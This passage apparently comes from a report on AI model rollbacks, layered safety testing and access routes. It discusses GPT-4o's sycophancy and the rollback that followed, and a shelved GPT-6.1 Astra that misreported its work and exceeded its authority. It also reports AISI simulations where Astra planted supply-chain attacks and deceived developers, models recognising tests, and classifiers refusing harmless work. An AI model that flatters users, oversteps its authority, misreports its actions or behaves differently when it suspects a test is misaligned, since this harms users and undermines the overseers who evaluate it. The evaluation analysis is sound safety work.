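None of these tasks teaches a model to give dangerous advice, but two of them badly damaged Llama's safety training, while Gemma hardly changed. The two models had started with almost the same rate of harmful answers, so that rate did not predict how easily later training would affect them. Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, raising the rate of harmful answers to more than 80% in both models.

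A company can protect an earlier fix by including examples of it in later training, or by limiting how much the new training can change the model. Qi and colleagues tried the second approach, with a loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of a reply. After training on the same three tasks, Llama gave harmful answers between 2.0% and 3.2% of the time. It learned to summarise and write queries almost as well as it had without the restriction, but it scored 37.4% in mathematics instead of 41.7%.

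The constraint also kept harmful answers below 5% after training on harmful examples. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers could therefore build this constraint into the service. It wouldn't help once people have their own copy of the weights, because they can train the model without it.

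## What does rolling back to an earlier version restore?

When new training makes a chatbot worse, the company running it can roll back to an earlier version. The servers load an older, saved set of weights, and users' messages go to that model instead. The rollback doesn't repair the faulty version, which would behave just as badly if the company put it back into service.

Rolling back also restores the older model's faults and removes the update's improvements. As a made-up example, suppose the old version flatters users in 20% of its replies about their plans and gets 10% of questions about recent events wrong. An update raises the flattery rate to 45% and lowers the error rate to 5%. Rolling back returns the flattery rate to 20% and the error rate to 10%.

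A large service moves its traffic back to the old version in stages, so two people who ask the same question during the move may get answers from different models. If the old version flatters users in 20% of replies and the new one in 45%, then when 60% of messages go to the old version, users see flattery in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30% of replies.

### What goes back with the weights

A reply depends on the context as well as the weights, and an operator who restores the old weights may not restore the old context. If engineers rewrote the system prompt while the faulty version was live and keep the new wording after the rollback, users get a combination of prompt and weights that the company may never have tested. Anthropic's tests with and without the claude.ai prompt showed that the same instruction can affect two models very differently.

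A rollback also leaves old conversations unchanged. When someone reopens a chat from the day before the rollback, the restored model gets a context full of the faulty version's replies. If the product has a memory of earlier chats, that text can reach new conversations too.

Operators have to roll back some safeguards along with the model. An operator that uses a probe to read activations, for example, needs the older probe that matches the restored weights.

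### Five days in April 2025

The best-documented rollback is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then monitored feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

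On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback to the older version was complete for free users and still under way for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

The prompt edit reached users sooner, but OpenAI went ahead with the rollback the next day, so it evidently didn't consider the edit sufficient. The company hasn't published how often the model flattered users before the update, after the edit or after the rollback. It's also unclear from OpenAI's account whether the Sunday edit stayed in place after the older weights were restored.

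### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it retrained the model with a combination of many small changes that it had tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

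OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one reply while reading it, and people often like to be agreed with. If the advice turns out badly weeks later, nobody goes back to change the rating. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

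An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Training combines several reward signals in a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Each r is one signal's score for a reply, and each w is that signal's share of the total. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each added signal scores the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

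| Signals used in training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One added signal with a 20% share | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Two added signals with 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the candid reply when either signal is added alone, but it favours the flattering reply when both are added. A company that tested each change separately would therefore have approved both.

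OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the real changes were more varied than those in the example. OpenAI doesn't report removing the changes one at a time, as xAI did with Grok's instructions, so the thumbs-up data's contribution to the problem is unknown. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used this data in training before. But in its first statement, OpenAI describes such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may only have increased the feedback's influence.

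Willison also suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Because remembered text is part of the context, any sycophancy it caused could have continued after the rollback.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI had four ways to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered areas such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related issues such as emotional reliance.

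The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A flattering chatbot harms people who ask innocent questions, so it could easily pass those tests.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will also do well in the A/B test, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better for its users.

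The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had favourable test results and launched the update despite these concerns, a decision it later called wrong. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

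It's easier to see the value of a vague objection in hindsight. Experienced testers probably find something odd in many updates, and a company that held back every such update would rarely improve its product. But OpenAI could have delayed this one without much harm while it looked for the cause of the testers' unease. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a brief release exposed a very large number of people to the fault.

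OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. A rollback quickly gives users the earlier model, but only changes like these make the same fault less likely in the next update.

### Was the restored version free of the fault?

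OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as "more balanced", which is a weaker claim than that it didn't flatter. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the older version had never had to pass one. In its first statement, OpenAI listed the rollback alongside further work on training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

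Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have had tests for sycophancy. He also wondered what those tests would have shown.

The answer would depend on the test. *Syco-bench* measures four kinds of sycophancy: siding with the user against a friend, moving towards the user's opinion, preferring an idea because it's the user's own, and playing along with delusions. Across models, scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a version that did well on one could still do badly on the others. This may also mean that some of the tests don't measure sycophancy well.

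News organisations tested the restored chatbot informally. When a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it offered to explore the idea metaphorically and added that there was no evidence of any human being a literal deity. The reply was sensible, but this was only one test, and a sycophantic model may answer differently if the user rewords the prompt slightly (Fortune, 2025).

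The restored version is also hard for researchers to measure. OpenAI's two statements don't give its version number, but it was probably the update of 27 March 2025, which developers could use through the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest". That name always pointed to a recent version, not a fixed one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no fixed version of GPT-4o after the one dated 20 November 2024. A study that tested the November version measured neither the faulty April model nor, most likely, the one that replaced it.

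Later evidence suggests that GPT-4o still tended to please users. In OpenAI's October 2025 comparison, GPT-4o gave about 1.7 times as many undesired replies as the new GPT-5 in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again between April and October, so the comparison doesn't test the rollback itself. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". This was only an opinion, but he was better placed to judge than most critics.

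The rollback most likely removed the flattery that the April update added and left GPT-4o's earlier, milder tendency to flatter.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a second time, this time because many users protested its removal. It had replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and soon restored it for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their earlier rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

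In April, users complained that GPT-4o was too eager to please, but in August some of them wanted its warmth back. Both the warmth and the flattery came from the same model, so OpenAI couldn't restore the warmth without the flattery.

Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Many posters valued the relationship they had built over long use, and some questioned whether the newer models were an adequate replacement. The posts come from people who had joined a campaign, so they're good evidence of why some users cared but not of how many did.

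OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about two weeks before it did so. It gave low use as a reason, and wrote that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more ways to adjust their warmth. GPT-4o left different parts of OpenAI's service at different times:

| Where people could use GPT-4o | Until |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as the default model | 7 August 2025 |
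| ChatGPT, as an option after its return | 13 February 2026 |
| API, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, fixed versions from August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

The dates come from Wu, from a help page by OpenAI, and from the list of coming shutdowns that OpenAI keeps for developers.

Retiring a model, unlike rolling one back, moves its users to a newer model. Users lose the old model's faults only if the replacement doesn't share them. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) still described GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. But in October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had announced that a new version of ChatGPT would offer a personality with more of what people liked about GPT-4o, for users who wanted it. A company can retire a model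 and still train the next one to behave similarly, in good ways or bad.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

The simplest way to avoid a rollback is to find the fault before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back.

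The model was also better than earlier ones at doing complex tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off in such decisions but said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts and then promised that deception and similar faults could block a launch. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. But the two cases aren't closely comparable. An agent that exceeds its authority can do much more damage than a chatbot that flatters, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny in September 2026 after its test models gained access to other organisations' systems.

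Ordinary users never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so after the cancellation they still had the models they already used. They missed out on the improvements, but they didn't have to adapt to a new model and then lose it. The cancellation didn't cover every GPT-6.1 model. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in its list for developers as replacements for older models.

Cancelling a release doesn't repair the model either. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI plans to use the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for future GPT-6 models. A base model has been pre-trained but hasn't had the later training that shapes how a chatbot behaves, so OpenAI can keep the pre-training and redo the later training. New models built on this base needn't inherit the deceptive behaviour if it came from the later training, but if it came from pre-training, further training may only suppress it.

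Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the earlier release to establish stronger safeguards. Bloomberg doesn't report whether the new model uses the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, so the release isn't evidence that OpenAI repaired the earlier model. The company may have trained a different one.

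### What an operator needs for a rollback

An operator can roll back only if it has kept a working copy of the earlier version and the software and settings that version needs. OpenAI had one in April 2025 because the update was only a few days old. A business that builds on someone else's model depends on the supplier to keep that copy. If the business uses a fixed, dated version, it can return to that version until the supplier shuts it down. But the supplier can change the model behind a name such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and a business that uses that name may have no way to get the previous model back.

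The operator also needs enough computers to run the old version for everyone. This is easiest when the two versions are the same size, because each server can swap one set of weights for the other. It is harder once the operator has moved its hardware to newer models. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown, so a model can be closed to the public while the company still has its weights.

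The main requirement for a rollback is that the earlier version doesn't have the fault. OpenAI could deal with most of the April flattery by going back one version because the latest update had made it much worse. A rollback would have worked poorly against the goblin habit, which had lasted through several versions by the time OpenAI found its cause. To remove it by rollback alone, OpenAI would have had to return to a version before GPT-5.1 and give up every improvement since then.

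Even then, the fault could return with the next update. Like the goblin habit, flattery could get into later training data through the faulty model's replies and the thumbs-up ratings users gave them. After a rollback, a company therefore has to check the data it collected while the faulty version was live before training another model on it.

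## How can a test tell a fixed model from a fixed product?

A tester can find out what a fix changed by running the same conversations on the model alone, then again as each layer of the chatbot is added. Someone who tests only the finished product, as news organisations did after the GPT-4o rollback, learns how often users encounter the fault but not whether the model has become less likely to produce it.

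### The same conversations, four ways

The tester needs four setups: the bare model, the model with its system prompt, the model with its prompt and classifiers, and the full app with its router and product limits. The tester runs the same conversations through each setup before and after the fix. The table uses invented figures for the chatbot that flatters users in 20 of every 100 replies about their plans.

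| Flattering replies per 100 | Bare model | With system prompt | With classifiers too | Full app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After a new system prompt | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After a new classifier | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| After routing to another model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| After fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After each fix, the rate first falls at the layer the company changed. If the company altered decoding or added steering, the tester needs another setup with only that software switched on.

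The layers of a real product interact, so published results are less tidy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models worked as agents in simulated office software, where a careless agent could leak data or buy something without permission. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval.

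| Runs with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, as users get it | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra's rate was 5 points lower than Sol's with the policy in place and 15.4 points lower without it. Testing only the default setup, which included the policy, would have shown about a third of the model's improvement, because the policy was already preventing many of Sol's mistakes. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change in training.

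A single document can also mix test setups. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the product's other safeguards, and its deception tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception. But it tested replies to teenagers with the protections for under-18s on. Readers have to check the setup behind each figure before comparing them.

### Choosing the conversations

The test conversations should differ from the ones the company used to develop the fix. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is, according to its summary of its paper *Ask Don't Tell*. A test of the flattery fix should therefore include users who ask for an opinion, users who say they have already decided, and wordings that nobody on the repair team has seen. OpenAI took a similar approach to testing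 for jailbreaks. It had AI models write the attacks, and half of the attacks in each test came from a model whose output it had kept out of Astra's training.

Long conversations are harder to compare. A tester can replay the same user messages on every setup, but those messages stay the same even when the chatbot gives a better reply. A simulated user can react to each reply, but the conversations soon diverge, so the tester needs more of them to get a reliable average. OpenAI used simulated users for its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and graded every reply instead of just the last one.

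The test also needs harmless controls, because a chatbot that refuses every request would pass a test that only checks for flattery. These controls would include messages from people with sound plans who deserve encouragement. If the repaired chatbot finds fault with those plans too, the company has replaced flattery with unwarranted criticism.

Testers have to run control tasks to the end. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 refused harmless biology tasks as well as dangerous ones. On several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. A tester who checked only whether the model accepted the task would have missed those refusals.

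The tester should record the model's version, its settings, the date, and which model wrote each reply. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch and updated its biology classifier in August. Tests run in June and September could therefore give different results even with the same weights.

### Two products with the same score

Suppose that chatbot A's bare model replies badly to 10% of risky messages and its classifiers catch 95% of the bad replies. Chatbot B's bare model replies badly to 1%, and its classifiers catch half of those. Users of both see the same rate:

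A: 10% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5%

B: 1% × (1 − 0.50) = 0.5%

The product score depends on both how often the model replies badly and what share of those cases the classifiers catch, so testing the product alone can't separate the two. A's model is ten times as likely as B's to reply badly, which matters if something goes wrong with the classifiers. If an engineer switches them off by mistake, A's users see bad replies to 10% of risky messages and B's users to 1%. If people start phrasing requests in ways that halve the share the classifiers catch, A's rate rises to 5.25% and B's to only 0.75%.

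Testing the bare model also takes fewer conversations. In 1,000 risky messages, each finished product would let through about five bad replies, though chance could easily make that two or nine. One bare model would produce about 100 bad replies and the other about 10, a difference too large to be chance. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. A tester who finds none in 500 independent conversations can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

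### Layers that miss the same cases

A company with several safeguards might test each one separately and multiply the miss rates. If two classifiers each miss 10% of bad replies, this gives 10% × 10% = 1%. The calculation is right only if a reply that gets past the first classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

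If the two classifiers miss exactly the same replies, the last term is 1 and 10% get through, ten times the estimate.

The truth will usually lie between these extremes. Suppose 80% of bad replies use ordinary wording, which each classifier misses 2% of the time, and 20% use unusual wording, which each misses 42% of the time. Each still misses 10% overall (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42%). But even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both will miss

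0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%

That's more than three times the 1% the company expected, and nearly all of it comes from unusual wording. The model's own safety training is also a layer, and it can fail on the same requests. For example, a request in a language that was rare in the training data might get past both the model's refusals and a classifier trained mostly on English.

The remedy is to test each layer on the attacks that the earlier layers let through. In Anthropic's test of its first constitutional classifiers, the output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. Multiplying the input classifier's miss rate by that quarter gives the share of attacks that got past both, even if the output classifier would have missed a far smaller share of all the attacks.

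### Independent tests of Fable 5

When companies that test AI models tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers flagged many of their questions. The companies had to decide how to score a question that Fable 5 refused or that Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place.

Vals AI ran Fable 5 through the API and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever it refused. This combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

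If the two scores come from the same runs, we can estimate how often Fable 5 refused. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Opus 4.8 got right after Fable 5 refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. It was therefore right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered.

Fable 5's low score on GPQA shows how often its safeguards blocked its answers, and is no evidence that the underlying model is bad at science. The GPQA questions were in effect harmless controls, and the classifiers did very badly on them. Anthropic's August update may well have improved this result. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the problem with science.

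Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release, also included Opus 4.8's answers in its scores. It recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure for ordinary use was under 5% of sessions. The units differ, but benchmarks also contain far more hard science than most people's conversations do.

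Blending matters much less when fallbacks are rare. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, with Opus 4.8 answering as the fallback on 9% of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 got all of those tasks right, Fable 5 got 48% of the rest right. If Opus 4.8 got none right, Fable 5 got 58% of the rest right. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% at most on the whole exam, so Fable 5's true figure is probably near 53%.

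Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, came closest to separating the two models. Its evaluators scored the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone apart from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken over. This took some work, because they had run Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which recorded the switch in a log and not in the reply. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

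| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

GPT-5.5 did about as well on all tasks as on the undiverted ones, which suggests that Fable 5's lower score came mainly from the switch rather than from the diverted tasks being harder. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but that share implies an overall pass rate of 21.0%, which does not exactly match the reported rate. They may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

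In September, Vals AI again published two scores, for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line work. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.02% with two Opus models helping on 23 of the 267 tasks, or 79.03% if those 23 tasks counted as failures. That is 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks succeeded. Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 tasks it did alone, or 86.5%.

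A developer should expect something like the first score with the same fallbacks and the second without them. The 86.5% score is the best guide to the model itself, but only for tasks that don't trigger the classifiers.

### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

None of those companies could test Fable 5's bare model, because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. AISI had better access to GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release with the cyber classifiers switched off. It published the results on 28 September 2026.

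To test whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack, AISI gave it hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Other language models simulated all the tools and websites, so the attacks harmed nobody.

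This is good evidence that Astra's weights allow such behaviour and that Astra was more prone to it in this situation than its predecessors. But the rate depended heavily on the instructions. In OpenAI's account of AISI's work, the count was 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the task didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 in 500 when the task ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, and neither account explains the difference. AISI may have changed the scenarios or how it counted between the two.

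Another test without production safeguards ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and Astra may have generalised from that training better in one scenario than in the other. So even without the classifiers, a test measures a model's tendency only in the situations it includes.

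AISI's result can't show how often the public version of Astra attacks anyone. That depends on three things:

attacks per run = s × b × m

Here s is the share of runs that put the model in such a situation, b is the share of those runs in which it attacks, and m is the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. AISI measured b for its own scenarios. If b is 29.2%, safeguards that miss 1% of attacks would let one through in about 0.3% of such runs, and safeguards that miss 20% would let one through in about 5.8%. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that isn't a measurement of m.

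The simulated user can also affect the result. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had worked out that the reply was probably automatic. A real person might have said no. But many people leave agents to work unattended, and an agent that treats silence or a stock reply as consent could do real damage.

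AISI had a good reason to use a simulation. In July, it had run a different cybersecurity challenge 122 times with live internet access, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it. Safeguards also protect people outside the test, so a tester who removes them has to keep the model strictly isolated.

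### Models that recognise a test

A simulation is safer, but the model may detect that it isn't real. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

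A fix can look better than it is if the retrained model suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 27.7% of tests, the measured rate is 7.2%. If a retrained version suspects 41.1%, the measured rate falls to 5.9% even though nothing has changed for users.

A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more careless. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But OpenAI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their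 limits.

Tests can be more realistic if they start from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was, and had Sol and Astra each write the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. The simulation wasn't perfect, since Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of its attempts, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

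This makes it unlikely that openly stated suspicion explains the improvement. It can't rule out suspicion that the model never writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A company that has repaired a chatbot should therefore also compare the test results with how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use after release.

### The case for each kind of test

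Tests of a bare model show what a product's other safeguards have to prevent. In December 2026, AISI published a test called Zero Energy, in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had asked the models to attack, so this test measured their ability, unlike the September test.

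Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still useful to a company deciding how much to invest in classifiers, because it shows what an attacker might gain if the classifiers failed.

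The main argument for product tests is that nobody outside the company or a few institutes uses the bare model. A business choosing a chatbot needs to know how often its own staff will get a useful answer. Product tests also catch faults in how the parts work together, such as the software that kept sending text after Anthropic's classifier had flagged a reply. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a product's score can become outdated, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. A bare-model score stays valid until the weights change.

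The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate the model itself, including with adversarial tests. Other duties apply to the system. For example, a chatbot generally must be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious.

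The two sets of duties can fall on different companies. If a shop builds an assistant on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the shop for the assistant. The Act requires OpenAI to give the shop enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The shop needs this information because it usually can't test the bare model itself, and OpenAI can't test a system prompt that the shop hasn't written yet.

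## Who can still reach the model without the fix?

A shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model gets the model without ChatGPT's system prompt or conversation limits. Other people can also reach a chatbot's model without going through the chatbot, with or without the maker's permission. A fix in the weights stays with the model however people reach it, but a fix outside the weights, such as a change to the system prompt, protects only the people whose access passes through the layer where the company made it.

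The table shows what usually happens, though services differ.

| Route | System prompt and product limits | Classifiers and routing | Training in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another app on the same model | Left behind | Usually kept | Kept |
| A developer's API call | Left behind | Blocking kept, switching often not automatic | Kept |
| Approved access | Depends on the product | Relaxed for the approved subject | Kept |
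| The maker's staff and agents | Up to the maker | Up to the maker | Kept if they use the repaired version |
| An outside evaluator | Often left off | Sometimes switched off | Kept |
| Downloaded open weights | Left behind | Kept only if the downloader runs them | Kept until someone retrains the copy |
| Stolen closed weights | Left behind | Left behind | Kept until someone retrains the copy |

Steering and special decoding settings are also applied by software outside the weights, so someone who downloads or steals the weights doesn't get them either. A LoRA fix survives only if its added weights are included with the original ones. A rollback has no effect for anyone who can still call the faulty version.

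### Other apps and the API

A new app starts without the instructions that the model's maker uses in its own product. OpenAI put its ban on mentioning goblins in Codex, so a company building a writing assistant on the same model would have had to add its own ban. More serious faults also return without the maker's instructions, as they did when Anthropic tested conversations about suicide and self-harm without the claude.ai prompt. A developer who writes two lines of instructions for a homework tutor should plan for similar results.

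Classifiers usually still apply however someone reaches the model, because the company runs them on its own servers and every request passes through those servers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists nine products, from its phone app to its add-in for Microsoft 365, in which a flagged request moves to a weaker model automatically. On the API, the same request gets only a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. A refusal is enough to withhold a dangerous answer, but it would be a poor result for a router meant to help people in distress, because they would get no answer.

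An app can also give people less access to a model than the API does. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos 5 and then its successors since August 2026, but its users can't send the model messages of their own. They choose code to scan and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Someone who can only receive a patch has much less opportunity to do that. A description of a flaw could still help an attacker, so the protection depends partly on customers scanning only code they own.

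### Approved access

Some people need the abilities that a fix blocks. For example, a security team can't test its defences with a model that refuses to attack anything. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Mythos 5, which followed in June, has the same weights as Fable 5 but not its cybersecurity safeguards.

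Anthropic has since opened later Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1, to a much wider group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and building attack tools | Up to 75 |
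| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must prove their identity with government photo ID and describe their security work. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

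For approved users, the programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers stay on. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier, and it warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. It also keeps records of what people do with the model to look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps these records for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

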